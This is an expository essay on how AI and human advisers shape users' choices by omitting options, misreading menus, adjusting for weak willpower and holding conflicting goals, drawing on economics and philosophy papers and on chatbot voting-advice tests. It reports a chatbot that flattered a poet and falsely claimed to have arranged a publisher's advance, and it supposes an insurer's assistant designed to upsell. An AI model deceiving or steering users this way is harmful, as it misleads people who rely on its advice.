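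Long conversations with an AI can change what people want, even when nobody designed it to do so. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, claimed to have negotiated a 100,000-yuan advance from a publisher, and gave him a place to meet an agent and sign the contract. He went, but nobody came. Besides giving him false information, the chatbot had helped turn his pastime into an ambition. Ji argues that AI systems can make some futures look desirable and within reach while others drop out of view, so that a person drifts in a direction but feels she has chosen it. The argument is conceptual, and a single extreme case cannot show how often this happens.

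Not every change of this kind is harmful. A good teacher changes what students want, and the patient who talks through side effects may understand for the first time what they would mean for her. Before recommending anything, an adviser could ask the user what matters to her, then keep her answer and show it to her if her priorities later change. If she can explain the change by something she has learned since, she has good reason to regard the new aims as her own. But she has reason to go back to her first answer if her only explanation is that the adviser kept recommending the same thing.

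## What happens when the adviser determines which options the user considers?

An adviser can change what a user does by mentioning only some of her options, even if it doesn't change her aims or tell her anything false. If she could apply for five jobs and the adviser mentions three, she will probably apply for one of those three.

### Options the user has never thought of

The user with the job offer might be able to ask to work remotely for part of the week. If the idea has never occurred to her, economists say that she is *unaware* of the option. If she had thought of asking but doubted that the firm would agree, she would be uncertain, and she could estimate the chance and try to find out more. When she is unaware, a whole row is missing from her decision table. She has no estimate for an adviser to correct, and comparing the options she knows about more carefully won't show her the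 missing one.

An adviser can help by adding an option the user hasn't considered, such as asking for remote work. Suppose accepting a job offer is worth 5 to the user, declining it 6, and accepting it with remote work 8. If there is an even chance that the firm would agree, and asking has no downside, then asking is worth 7 on average, because she gets 8 if the firm agrees and can still decline the offer, which is worth 6, if it refuses.

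She may also suspect that she has overlooked something without knowing what. She can then ask what else she could do, but she can't tell from the answer whether the adviser has left anything out.

### When a longer list makes the user worse off

An extra option cannot hurt someone who compares every option correctly and without effort, since she can ignore it. But people tend to stop at the first option that seems acceptable, and a longer list can make them worse off.

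Suppose a user reads a list of jobs from the top and applies for the first one she rates at 7 or more. Only one job on her list meets that standard, and it is worth 9 to her. The adviser adds jobs worth 7 each and shuffles the list. With one addition, she is equally likely to reach either job first, so the average value of her choice falls from 9 to 8. With nine additions, it falls to 7.2. She would be content with any of the added jobs, but each one makes her more likely to stop before she reaches the best job.

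Additions help her if nothing on the original list was good enough, or if the new job is better than the one she would have picked. The order also matters, because an adviser that knows her aims can put the best job at the top, and then the additions do no harm. If it doesn't know her aims, whichever job it puts first gets an advantage unrelated to what she wants.

*When more is less*, a 2017 paper by Juan Lleras and colleagues, models people with limited attention. It assumes that anyone who notices an option in a list would still notice it if other options were removed, but might miss it if more were added.

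### How an AI can misread a menu

The adviser may itself consider the wrong options. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, model an AI that receives a *menu*, the set of options the user is choosing from, and makes its recommendation in two steps:

1. It interprets the menu, and may drop some options or add others that the user cannot choose.
2. It recommends whichever option it ranks highest in the menu as it has interpreted it.

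The user sees only the recommendation. Kops and Tsakas give the example of someone who asks an AI for the most interesting paper on political polarisation in the economics literature. She means papers in economics journals, but the AI interprets "economics" more broadly and recommends one from the *Annual Review of Political Science*.

The *interpretation operator* *I* turns each menu *S* into *I*(*S*), the menu as the AI interprets it, which contains at least one option. Kops and Tsakas require *I* to satisfy *monotonicity*, which means that if every option in *S* is also in a larger menu *T*, then every option in *I*(*S*) is also in *I*(*T*). So if the AI considers an option in a short menu, it still considers that option when the user adds more. The AI can misunderstand both "economics" and "social science", as long as everything it considers economics is also something it considers social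 science. Monotonicity is the reverse of what Lleras and colleagues assumed about people, and an AI that loses track of options in long lists does not fit the model.

Suppose an AI recommends declining a job offer when the user can only accept or decline, but recommends accepting when she can also ask for a later start. By the usual standards this is irrational, because adding an option that the AI doesn't recommend should not make accepting better than declining. In the model, this can happen because the AI may have overlooked accepting the first time. We can also infer from the two answers that the AI ranks accepting above declining, because it considered declining when there were two options, so by monotonicity it also considered declining when there were three, and it still recommended accepting.

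Whenever the AI recommends one option from a shorter menu and a different one from a longer menu that contains all the same options, the two recommendations reveal part of its ranking in this way. Kops and Tsakas prove that a set of recommendations fits the model if and only if the revealed parts never form a cycle. There would be a cycle if the same AI recommended accepting when the user could accept or ask for more money, but declining when she could also decline. Its recommendations would then rank accepting both above and below declining, which no monotonic misreading could explain.

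### Good recommendations from the wrong ranking

Kops and Tsakas warn that all of an AI's recommendations may agree with a user's preferences even though its own ranking is different. Suppose a user ranks moving to the new city first, working remotely second and commuting every week third. The AI ranks commuting first, moving second and working remotely third, but it treats "commuting" as a synonym for "working remotely".

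| User's options | Options the AI considers | Recommendation | User's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move, work remotely | Move, work remotely | Move | Move |
| Move, commute | Move, work remotely | Move | Move |
| Work remotely, commute | Work remotely | Work remotely | Work remotely |
| All three | Move, work remotely | Move | Move |

All four recommendations are right for her, but only because the AI's misreading hides the fact that its ranking differs from hers. If the developers corrected the misreading, the AI would recommend commuting, her least favourite option, whenever it was available. Kops and Tsakas suggest that training an AI to interpret choices correctly can solve the problem when its recommendations fit their model, but that is true only if the AI's ranking is also right.

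The user could learn more by giving the AI commuting as the only option. If it answered "work remotely", she would know that it had misread her, though not where it ranked commuting. If it answered "commute", then under the model it must also have considered commuting in the other menus and rejected it, so its ranking would have to match hers. But few people ask for advice when they have only one option.

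### Consistent answers from outside the menu

Kops and Tsakas then add a stronger condition, *double monotonicity*, which requires both monotonicity and its converse. The converse says that if every option in *I*(*S*) is in *I*(*T*), then every option in *S* is in *T*. The AI in the commuting example violates the converse because it reads "commute" and "work remotely" as the same menu. Under double monotonicity, the AI can misread menus only by consistently relabelling the options, so it may mistake one option for another but never mistakes two options for the same one. Anyone who knew all its recommendations could then work out both the relabelling and its complete ranking.

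Such an AI can still give terrible advice. Kops and Tsakas show this with three options, which could be jobs in Leeds, York and Hull. The AI and the user both rank Leeds first, York second and Hull third, but the AI mistakes Leeds for York, York for Hull and Hull for Leeds.

| User's options | Options the AI considers | Recommendation | On the menu? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | York | York | No |
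| York | Hull | Hull | No |
| Hull | Leeds | Leeds | No |
| Leeds, York | York, Hull | York | Yes |
| York, Hull | Hull, Leeds | Leeds | No |
| Leeds, Hull | York, Leeds | Leeds | Yes |
| All three | All three | Leeds | Yes |

The AI ranks the jobs as the user does and always recommends the best of those it considers. Yet in four of the seven cases, it recommends a job she can't have. When she can choose between Leeds and York, it recommends York, although she prefers Leeds. She would miss that mistake if she only checked whether she could follow the advice.

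Kops and Tsakas rule out such mistakes with the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, a standard economic test of consistency. If the AI recommends Leeds when York is available, it must never recommend York when Leeds is available. The AI in the table fails this test because it recommends York when the options are Leeds and York, but Leeds when all three options are available.

Kops and Tsakas state that an AI reads every menu correctly and follows a single ranking if and only if it satisfies this axiom. Their proof also assumes that the AI's recommendations are always on the menu, which must be checked separately. An AI that answered "Leeds" to every question would satisfy the axiom even when the user had no offer from Leeds. Staying on the menu is not enough either, since Kops and Tsakas show that this alone reveals nothing about the AI's ranking.

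An AI that passes both checks is consistent, but its ranking may still be wrong for the user. For example, an AI that always ranked the job with the longest hours first would pass. The user still has to compare the AI's ranking with her own.

### What a user would have to observe

These results assume that someone knows what the AI would recommend from every possible menu. Three options can form seven menus and ten options can form 1,023, including single-option menus. The model also assumes that the AI always gives the same answer to the same question, whereas a language model's answer may vary. Kops and Tsakas leave such variation to future research.

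A developer or auditor could test the AI's ranking with thousands of queries, but would still need a complete list of the options. A user who doesn't know that she could work remotely can't test how the AI ranks remote work. She would also need her own full ranking to compare with the AI's, which can be hard to produce, as the business students who forgot important objectives show.

Even a perfectly measured ranking doesn't show the reasons behind it. If an AI ranks moving to a new firm above staying, it may think that the firm is sound, or that salary matters more to the user than living near her family. If either belief were mistaken, she would correct it differently from the other.

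### An adviser that hides moderate options

An adviser with its own interests may leave options out on purpose. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, study a *principal* who lets an *agent* choose for her from a list she has approved. The agent knows about more options than she does, and he first decides which of them to tell her about. She then approves a list, which can include only options she can name. After that, he learns exactly what the situation requires and chooses from the list.

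One of their examples is a procurement manager who buys products for a firm. Suppose he buys laptops, and his preferred price for a given job is equally likely to be anywhere between $1,000 and $2,000. The firm's preferred price is always $200 lower than his. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the price paid and its preferred price.

If the firm knew about every laptop, it would let him choose any that cost up to $1,600. On jobs where he would like to spend more than that, he wants to spend $1,800 on average, so the firm wants to spend $1,600 on average.

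Now suppose the firm knows of no laptop near that limit. Auster and Pavoni's formula implies that he should hide every model between about $1,434 and $1,766 and reveal all the others. The firm then has to decide whether to approve the $1,766 laptop. If it refuses, he will have to use a $1,434 laptop even for the most demanding jobs. Both prices are equally far from $1,600, so the firm is indifferent, and the model assumes that an indifferent firm does what he prefers. His average loss is about two thirds lower than under full disclosure, while the firm's average loss is about 24% higher.

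The $1,600 laptop is the one he most needs to hide, because a firm that knew about it would approve it and nothing more expensive. By hiding it and the models close to it in price, he loses a little on jobs for which he would have chosen one of the cheaper hidden models, but he gains more on jobs that call for an expensive machine. Auster and Pavoni prove that, under conditions that make a simple upper limit best for the firm, the adviser reveals every option if and only if the firm already knows about the option at that limit. In the laptop example, he hides a wider range of models the more his preferences differ from the firm's.

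This result depends on the firm's unawareness. If the firm could describe a $1,600 laptop but didn't know whether anyone sold one, it could put the laptop on the approved list just in case. In practice a firm could approve "any laptop up to $1,600", so the model fits products that are harder for the principal to describe, such as unfamiliar investments. Auster and Pavoni report some evidence from a survey of about 1,400 Italian investors. Those who knew less about finance said they had been offered fewer products, and the products seemed more extreme to them. The survey relied on what investors remembered and how they saw the products, so it can't show that advisers deliberately hid moderate ones.

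Auster and Pavoni also consider letting the agent propose new options once he knows what the job requires. They find conditions under which this always helps the principal, for any fixed set of options revealed at the start. But it also gives the agent a reason to save some options for later. *Iterated Revelation* (2023) addresses the related problem of how to give experts an incentive to reveal options that are new to others.

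The model fits an AI agent that shops from a list its user has approved better than it fits an adviser that leaves the final choice to her. The AI doesn't need interests of its own for the model to apply, because the company that runs it may have some. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*, points out that advertising gives chatbot companies a reason to steer users towards conversations where they can show relevant ads. A user who hears about one modest option and one extravagant one can partly protect herself by asking about options in between.

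### Options that language models leave out

Some of the clearest measurements come from elections, which have an official list of options. In October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with two established online voting tools. Its *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots ranked either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in more than 80%. It also reports that the chatbots almost never mentioned some parties, such as the centre-right CDA, even when a user's views exactly matched the party's. TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog* adds that the authority did not think the bias was deliberate.

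The Dutch data protection authority tested five chatbots before the municipal elections of March 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's *Chatbots die stemadvies geven, negeren lokale partijen, klaagt AP* reports that when the chatbots named a first choice, it was a local party in only 1% of cases, although local parties had won 36% of the vote at the previous elections. Vote share is a rough standard, because the right advice depends on the user's views. But Security.NL's *AP adviseert opnieuw om AI-chatbots niet te gebruiken voor stemadvies* reports that the chatbots could hardly name any local parties, and the authority suggested that their training had included too little about these parties. The chatbots still gave voting advice in 93% of cases.

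The two tests probably reveal different faults. A chatbot that can't name the local parties lacks information about them, and a list of the parties standing would help. The CDA is a long-established national party, so the chatbots must have had information about it but failed to match it to the users who shared its views. Parliamentary papers from the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, cite a broadcaster's report of the opposite error, in which a voting aid recommended parties that weren't standing.

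Language models may also avoid recommending an option that they could readily describe. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared the advice of four models with the top-voted comments on 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum about relationships. It used word lists to score how far each reply leaned towards leaving the partner, from 0 to 1. The top comments averaged 0.58, and the models averaged between 0.20 and 0.40. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment told her to start making an exit plan, whereas GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation and couples counselling.

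The gap was wider on 153 posts where at least 70% of the comments talked about leaving. There the top comments averaged 0.87 and the models between 0.34 and 0.57. Part of the difference comes from how van Nuenen selected the posts, since comments in threads mostly about leaving are bound to score high. A better comparison uses the 891 posts that all four models had classified as involving harm. On these, the comments averaged 0.64 and the models 0.39, so the gap remained even when the models had identified harm.

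Van Nuenen treats the forum only as a baseline. Its voters reward blunt answers, so it is not a standard of good advice. Van Nuenen also chose inexpensive models to keep costs down, and the strongest current models may behave differently. When van Nuenen asked the models to answer as a commenter on the forum would, the gap in recommendations to leave shrank by 38%, so the models could suggest leaving more often than they did by default.

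When an answer leaves out an option, the user can't tell whether the model failed to think of it or considered it and preferred something else. Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) separate these possibilities in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* by distinguishing how a model generates candidates, filters them and makes its final choice. They asked each of six models to choose between a car it had recommended and one that an online community had suggested, without saying which was which. The models chose the community's car in only 1.9% to 6.5% of the cases where the two differed. Reminding a model of an option it left out will therefore seldom change its recommendation, at least for cars. It may still help the user, who can then compare the cars herself. Hallak and colleagues caution that the community's suggestion may be poor advice, so the models were not necessarily wrong to prefer their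 own.

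## What should an adviser recommend when the user cannot or will not do the best thing?

An adviser may know the best option and still have reason not to recommend it, because the user can't or probably won't carry it out. Suppose a user wants to change careers, and the adviser thinks a two-year evening course would serve her best. She may lack the money or the entry qualifications, or she may have both but dread losing her evenings. Or she may be keen to enrol but have dropped out of two similar courses, and will probably drop out of this one.

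### Limits, costs and predictions

An adviser should rule out options that the user cannot take because of a lack of money, a legal bar or a lack of ability. If no college would admit the user, for example, a college course is not an option, however good its results would be. But the adviser should first check whether an earlier step, such as getting a loan or passing an entrance exam, would make an option possible.

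Suppose a user is considering a course that would lead to a new career but take up her free evenings for two years. If the career is worth 10 to her and losing the evenings takes away 3, the course is worth 7 and should remain an option. An adviser that dropped it because it looked exhausting would be making that trade-off for her.

The forecast should include the risk that she drops out, along with the risk that the college closes, even though whether she keeps going to class is up to her. In 1978 the philosopher Holly Smith, then writing as Holly Goldman, suggested testing whether a person can do something later by asking whether she would do it if she wanted to now. By this test, finishing the course is an option the user can choose if deciding today to finish would lead her to do so. If her resolve would be gone by February whatever she decides today, the adviser has to treat her finishing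 as something that may or may not happen.

Before an adviser predicts that a user will lack the willpower to take the option it thinks best, it should ask whether that option is best for this user. A patient who refuses a treatment with heavy side effects may mind them more than the adviser assumed. If so, her refusal is evidence about her aims, and the adviser should revise its estimate of them.

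Advice takes effort to consider. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) point out that advice can improve an expert's decision only if it contradicts what the expert already thinks, and that experts spend a lot of time resolving such contradictions. Their system estimates how likely the expert is to accept a piece of advice, how much it would help and how much trouble it would cause, and withholds advice that would do more harm than good. For example, if a suggestion would bring a gain of 5 but the user has only a 20% chance of accepting it, it is worth 1 on average. If the effort of considering it is equivalent to a loss of 2, the adviser should leave it out. The researchers report that their system added more value than the alternatives, but they tested it partly on simulated behaviour, so the result depends on people responding to advice as the simulation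 assumes.

### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have argued for decades about what people should do when they can do the best thing but predictably won't, usually with an example that Jackson and Pargetter made famous in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the most qualified reviewer, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, the editor will find someone less qualified. Should he accept?

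*Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019) describes the two main answers to whether someone should agree to write a review that he could write but won't. *Actualists* hold that he ought to decline, because what he ought to do now depends on what he *would* do afterwards. *Possibilists* hold that he ought to accept, because what he ought to do now depends on what he *could* do afterwards, and accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. Both sides can agree about what he could do and what he would do.

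The main objection to possibilism is that following it may lead to the worst outcome. Christopher Woodard illustrates this with a nervous flyer. It would be best for her to buy a plane ticket and fly, but if she buys one, she won't board the plane. It is hard to believe that she should buy it anyway. Possibilists reply that she has an unconditional obligation to buy the ticket and fly, and a conditional obligation not to buy it if she won't fly.

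The main objection to actualism is that it excuses people too easily. Procrastinate escapes a duty only because he is unreliable, and a more conscientious professor in his place would have to do the work. In an extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could easily kill nobody on either day, yet actualism implies that he should kill one person today.

Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they accept part of the possibilist answer. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they separate how to evaluate options from which set of options to consider. If the options are accepting and declining, Procrastinate ought to decline. If the options are everything he could do over the coming months, he ought to accept and write. He can't both decline and accept, but in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist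 Obligations* (2009), they argue that he can still do everything he ought. If he did accept and write, it would be false that he wouldn't write, so he would have had no obligation to decline.

The drawback of this view is that "he ought to accept and write" does not imply "he ought to accept". This is less strange than it sounds, because "block a shaft" was bad advice in the miners case for a similar reason.

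The dispute matters less for advisers than for Procrastinate himself. Many possibilists agree that a friend who expects Procrastinate not to write the review should tell him to decline, because the friend must also do the best he can, and he can't write the review for Procrastinate. These possibilists still disagree with actualists about whether it is true that Procrastinate ought to decline.

### How likely does he have to be to write?

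The philosophers' example stipulates that Procrastinate won't write. A real adviser would only have a probability, *p*. Suppose that accepting and writing is worth 10, declining 6, and accepting and not writing 0. Accepting is then worth

10*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 10*p*,

which is more than 6 only if *p* is above 0.6. An adviser that thinks he has an even chance of writing should favour declining, since accepting is worth 5. If he has a 70% chance, it should favour accepting. A possibilist who ignored the forecast would compare 10 with 6 and favour accepting in both cases.

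The adviser may also be able to recommend something that makes the user more likely to do the best thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Apathetic Andy, who will give his spare money to charity tomorrow only if he spends tonight reading Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues for giving. An adviser should recommend that Andy read Singer tonight. The example is an objection to possibilism, which allows Andy to play video games tonight because he *could* still give tomorrow.

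If Procrastinate has an even chance of writing the review and could raise it to 80% by setting aside two days in his diary, accepting would be worth 8. That beats declining as long as giving up the two days is less than 2 worse for him. Or he could make failure less harmful by agreeing with the editor to pass the book on if he hasn't started within a month. If that raised the value of failure from 0 to 4, accepting would be worth 4 + 6*p*, where *p* is his chance of writing the review, and would beat declining if *p* were above one in three.

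### Advice in two parts

The adviser could also tell Procrastinate, "Accept and write the review. If you won't write it, decline." Possibilists can agree with the first sentence and actualists with the second, and Jackson and Pargetter accept both.

Michael McKinsey proposed in 1979 that a person's primary obligation is to do the best she can, and that if she won't, she has a secondary obligation to do the next best thing. Travis Timmerman instead distinguishes two senses of "ought". One of them, the practical "ought", takes a person's shortcomings into account. In that sense, it may be that she ought to do something wrong now to stop herself from doing something worse later.

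Two-part advice often removes the conflict because the adviser no longer has to predict what the user will do. Suppose several professors are each asked to write a review, and only half would write it if they accepted. Accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and accepting without writing it is worth 0. Telling them all to decline yields 6 on average, and telling them all to accept yields 5. Telling them to accept if they would write the review and decline otherwise yields 8, provided each knows which half he is in.

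People tend to overestimate their own chances of success, however. Suppose that all the writers know they would write, but a share *k* of the others wrongly believe that they would too. The average is then

½ × 10 + ½ × 6(1 − *k*) = 8 − 3*k*.

This is still better than telling everyone to decline, as long as no more than two thirds of the non-writers deceive themselves. The adviser can reduce that share by giving the threshold and some evidence, such as "accept only if you are more than 60% likely to finish, and remember that you finished three of the last ten reviews you took on."

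Naming the fallback can also make the user less likely to do the best thing. A smoker who hears "stop smoking, or at least cut down" may settle for cutting down when she would otherwise have stopped. Suppose that stopping is worth 10 to her, cutting down 6 and carrying on 0. If the adviser mentions only stopping, she stops with probability *p* and otherwise carries on, so the advice is worth 10*p*. If it mentions both, she stops with probability *q* and otherwise cuts down, so the advice is worth

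10*q* + 6(1 − *q*) = 6 + 4*q*.

If *p* is below 0.6, naming the fallback helps even if it means she won't stop. If *p* is 0.9, it helps only if *q* stays above 0.75. Naming the fallback is therefore most likely to do harm when the user would probably have done the best thing otherwise but is tempted by the easier option.

An adviser can recommend that the smoker stop and bring up cutting down only if she tries and fails, because she will still be able to cut down then. Procrastinate can no longer decline once he has accepted and let the deadline pass, so his adviser has to bring up declining at the start, as with any fallback that won't be available later.

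### When users follow only some of the advice

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2026), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, study how an algorithm should adjust its recommendations when people will follow only some of them. Most algorithms that give advice compute the best course of action as if people will follow it completely.

Their model covers a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation the user faces next. She has a *baseline policy*, which is what she does in each situation without advice. The algorithm recommends another policy. At each step she follows the recommendation with probability θ, her *adherence level*, and otherwise does what she usually does:

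what she does = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × baseline policy.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that following good advice only some of the time can be worse than following none of it. In their example, the recommended route leads to the same destination as the user's usual one and offers a small extra reward on the way. But it passes through an unfamiliar situation where, when she doesn't follow the advice, she habitually takes a turn that leads to permanent losses. With one choice of numbers, she does worse than with no advice unless she follows at least 95% of the recommendations. They also prove that for any adherence level between 0 and 1, the harm can be arbitrarily large in some cases.

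Procrastinate has the same problem. Suppose he usually declines invitations to write reviews, and would usually leave a review unwritten if he did accept. The adviser recommends accepting and then writing, and he follows each step with probability θ. If declining is worth 6, accepting and writing is worth 10, and accepting without writing is worth 0, the result is worth 6(1 − θ) + 10θ² on average. When θ is 0.5, that is 5.5, which is less than the 6 he would get without advice. The advice helps only if θ is above 0.6, because he may accept and then go back to his old habit of not writing.

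The best recommendation under partial adherence therefore depends on the user's habits as well as on how often she follows advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that it is no harder to compute than the ordinary one, because the algorithm can fold her habits into its predictions and then solve a standard problem. They also establish several properties:

- If θ is close enough to 1, the algorithm can ignore partial adherence. If θ is close enough to 0, it should recommend what she already does.
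- Advice adjusted in this way never leaves her worse off on average than her baseline, and its value never falls as her adherence rises.
- If the algorithm knows only a range for θ and wants to guard against the worst case, it should plan for the lowest value in the range.
- If the decisions are independent, so that none affects what she faces later, partial adherence lowers the value of the advice but doesn't change what the best advice is.

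The last of these assumes that the user is equally likely to follow any advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend the model to cover the possibility that people are more willing to make small changes than large ones. Suppose an exercise plan is worth 10 to a user, but she would follow it only half the time and otherwise do what she does now, which is worth 4. A milder plan is worth 8, and she would follow it 90% of the time.

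Demanding plan: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7

Milder plan: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6

The adviser should recommend the milder plan because the user would follow it more often. If she followed both plans equally often, the demanding one would work better, unless she followed neither.

Recommending the demanding plan, with the milder one as a fallback for anyone who won't follow it, can do better than recommending either alone. Suppose these percentages describe a group of users, half of whom would follow the demanding plan. If the adviser recommended only the milder plan, all of that half and 80% of the rest would follow it. With both plans offered, the average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4) = 8.6. Mentioning the milder plan may tempt some people away from the demanding one. But if 80% of the others still follow the milder plan, offering both is better than recommending only the milder plan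 as long as more than about 14% of users choose the demanding one.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also measured how much an algorithm loses by ignoring partial adherence in two standard test problems. In one, an operator decides when to repair a machine that wears out. In the other, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high drug dose as a patient's health changes, and higher doses are more burdensome. If the doctor followed every recommendation, the best policy would be a low dose in the two healthiest states and a high dose in the other three.

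| Problem | What the user does without advice | Largest loss from ignoring partial adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Never repairs | 13.34% |
| Machine | Repairs only in the worst states | 4.01% |
| Patient | Always gives a low dose | 6.52% |
| Patient | Always gives a medium dose | 0.97% |
| Patient | Always gives a high dose | Close to 0% |

The losses are measured against the best adjusted recommendation. For the doctor who otherwise always gives a low dose, the ordinary recommendation remains the best one only if she follows it at least 82% of the time, while for the doctor who otherwise always gives a high dose, 20% is enough. An adviser that knew only how often a user follows advice therefore could not tell whether it needed to adjust. These simulations are simplified, so the percentages are little guide to how large the losses would be with real patients.

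Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a field study in which Jiankun Sun and colleagues tried a rougher adjustment. Workers in Alibaba's warehouses often overruled an algorithm that recommended which box to use. The researchers changed the recommendations that workers were more than 50% likely to overrule. Workers then overruled the algorithm 19.3% less often, and packing time fell by 4.5%. But the original algorithm didn't account for items that can be folded or squashed, so some workers had good reason to overrule it.

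### When users follow the advice too closely

If the advice is right and already allows for the user's habits, it is good for her to follow more of it. That changes when she knows things the adviser doesn't. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, study people for whom going against a recommendation has a downside of its own. A judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice may face a backlash if the defendant commits a crime. Someone may also feel worse about a bad result if an adviser had warned against the choice that led to it.

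In this model, a person chooses between a safe and a risky action. She loses *c*₁ if she plays safe when the risky action would have succeeded, and *c*₂ if she takes the risky action and it fails. Without a recommendation, she should take the risky action if its probability of failure is at most *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). If the algorithm has recommended the safe action, she feels an extra loss *d* when the risky action fails, so her threshold falls to *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *d*). The recommendation can therefore change what she does even if it gives her no new information.

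Suppose a user with a job offer would lose 1 if she turned down a job that would have worked out, and 1 if she accepted one that didn't. She should accept if the chance of failure is at most one half. After talking to her future colleagues, she puts that chance at 38%. The adviser recommends staying in her current job, and she raises her estimate to 40%. If she would lose another 1 from blaming herself for ignoring the advice if the new job failed, her threshold drops to one third and she stays. She then loses 0.6 on average, whereas without the advice she would have accepted the offer and lost 0.4 on average.

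McLaughlin and Spiess do not count the extra loss as real harm, which makes sense for a judge who fears an audit. But a user who lives with the result may think her regret should count. If it does, her loss from accepting against the advice is 0.8, so staying is better once she has heard the advice. Silence would still have been better, because she would then have accepted with a loss of 0.4.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that decisions never get better, and may get worse, as the penalty for deviating from a recommendation rises. In some settings, every way of giving recommendations leads to worse decisions than giving none. This can't happen to someone who treats a recommendation purely as information and interprets it correctly.

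They suggest that an algorithm should make a recommendation less often if people are too reluctant to go against it. If users cling to "play it safe", the algorithm should recommend it only when the risk is higher than it would otherwise require. Their proof applies when this reluctance is small and assumes, among other things, that the user's private information is independent of the algorithm's, given the information they share.

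The best recommendation can differ from the algorithm's own best decision even when there is no penalty for deviating. In the paper's main example, the user and the algorithm have equally good private information. If taking a bad risk is four times as harmful as missing an opportunity, an algorithm that decided alone would choose the safe action whenever it estimated the risk at above 20%, but one that only advises should recommend the safe action when its estimate is above 50%. The user already accounts for the difference in harm when she decides, so the recommendation is most useful if it shows her whether the risk is above or below average.

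The algorithm could also return "don't know" in borderline cases. The user then learns that the risk is neither high nor low, and she can use what she knows without fear of defying a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm that normally reports risk scores might withhold them in such cases. Withholding a score loses some information, so it helps only if the score would have been of little use to the user but would have strongly influenced her choice.

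A conversational adviser can get some of the same benefit without hiding anything. It can tell the user with the job offer that its evidence is evenly balanced, and that what she learned from her future colleagues should probably decide her choice. It could still give its own estimate if she asks. It is unclear whether this would relieve her of the extra regret, because she may treat any estimate as a recommendation.

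### Is adjusted advice honest?

An adviser might recommend the milder exercise plan because it expects the user to give up the demanding one, but not tell her that reason. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, accepts that such advice can be false and still be right to give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his example of a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right.

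The example shows that an adviser may sometimes have good reason to say something false, but it is a poor guide to ordinary advice because the child can't be reasoned with and the stakes are enormous. Most users have asked for help and can understand that one plan is better but another is easier to stick to.

"You ought to follow the milder plan" may be true if actualism is correct and is false if possibilism is correct. In either case, the adviser can mislead the user by saying it. She will naturally take it to mean that the milder plan suits her best, and she may repeat it to a friend who would have kept to the demanding one. Saying "The milder plan is the best one for you" is worse, because the adviser is then denying that she could do anything better.

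Keeping quiet about the demanding plan also prevents her from correcting the adviser's forecast of how often she would follow it. The other plan is worth 7.6, so the demanding plan is the better recommendation if she would follow it more than 60% of the time (4 + 6 × 0.6 = 7.6). The adviser thinks she would follow it half the time. If she knows that she has a friend to train with and would follow it 90% of the time, the demanding plan is worth 9.4 to her, and she loses 1.8 because the adviser didn't mention it. The adviser won't discover the mistake either if it never recommends the demanding plan.

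The adviser can avoid all this in a couple of sentences: "The demanding plan would do you more good if you kept to it, but about half the people who start it give up. I'd suggest the milder one unless you have reason to think you'd stick with it." The recommendation is the same, but she now has the information she needs to reject it. A statistic about people in general may also discourage her less than a prediction about her own willpower. Some people would find even that disrespectful, and the section on paternalism discusses their complaint.

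Telling the user about a better but more demanding plan may make the milder one seem hardly worth doing, which would reduce the benefit of recommending it. The user can decide in advance whether to accept that risk. If she asks for "something I'll actually keep up", she has told the adviser to allow for her weaknesses, and it can recommend the milder plan without explaining the choice each time. It should still tell her about the more demanding one if she asks what she is missing.

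## How much can a user learn from an adviser with different goals?

The adviser that recommended the milder exercise plan was trying to do what was best for the user, but many advisers also have something to sell. Suppose a user asks an insurer's AI assistant how much flood cover to buy for her house. The assistant has the repair bills for similar houses, so it knows the right amount. She knows only that it is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000. The insurer earns more from larger policies, so it has built the assistant to get each customer to buy $10,000 more cover than is right for her. She knows about this goal, but she can't check anything the assistant tells her.

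Economists call such messages *cheap talk*, meaning that they don't directly affect anyone's payoff, bind nobody and cannot be verified. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information cheap talk can carry. In its model, an adviser observes the state of the world and sends a message to a user, who then chooses an action that affects them both. In the standard example, the state ω is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The best action for the user is ω and the best for the adviser is ω + *b*, so *b* measures the conflict between them. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and their own ideal. If 1 stands for $100,000, *b* is 0.1 in the insurance example.

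### Why only vague advice is believable

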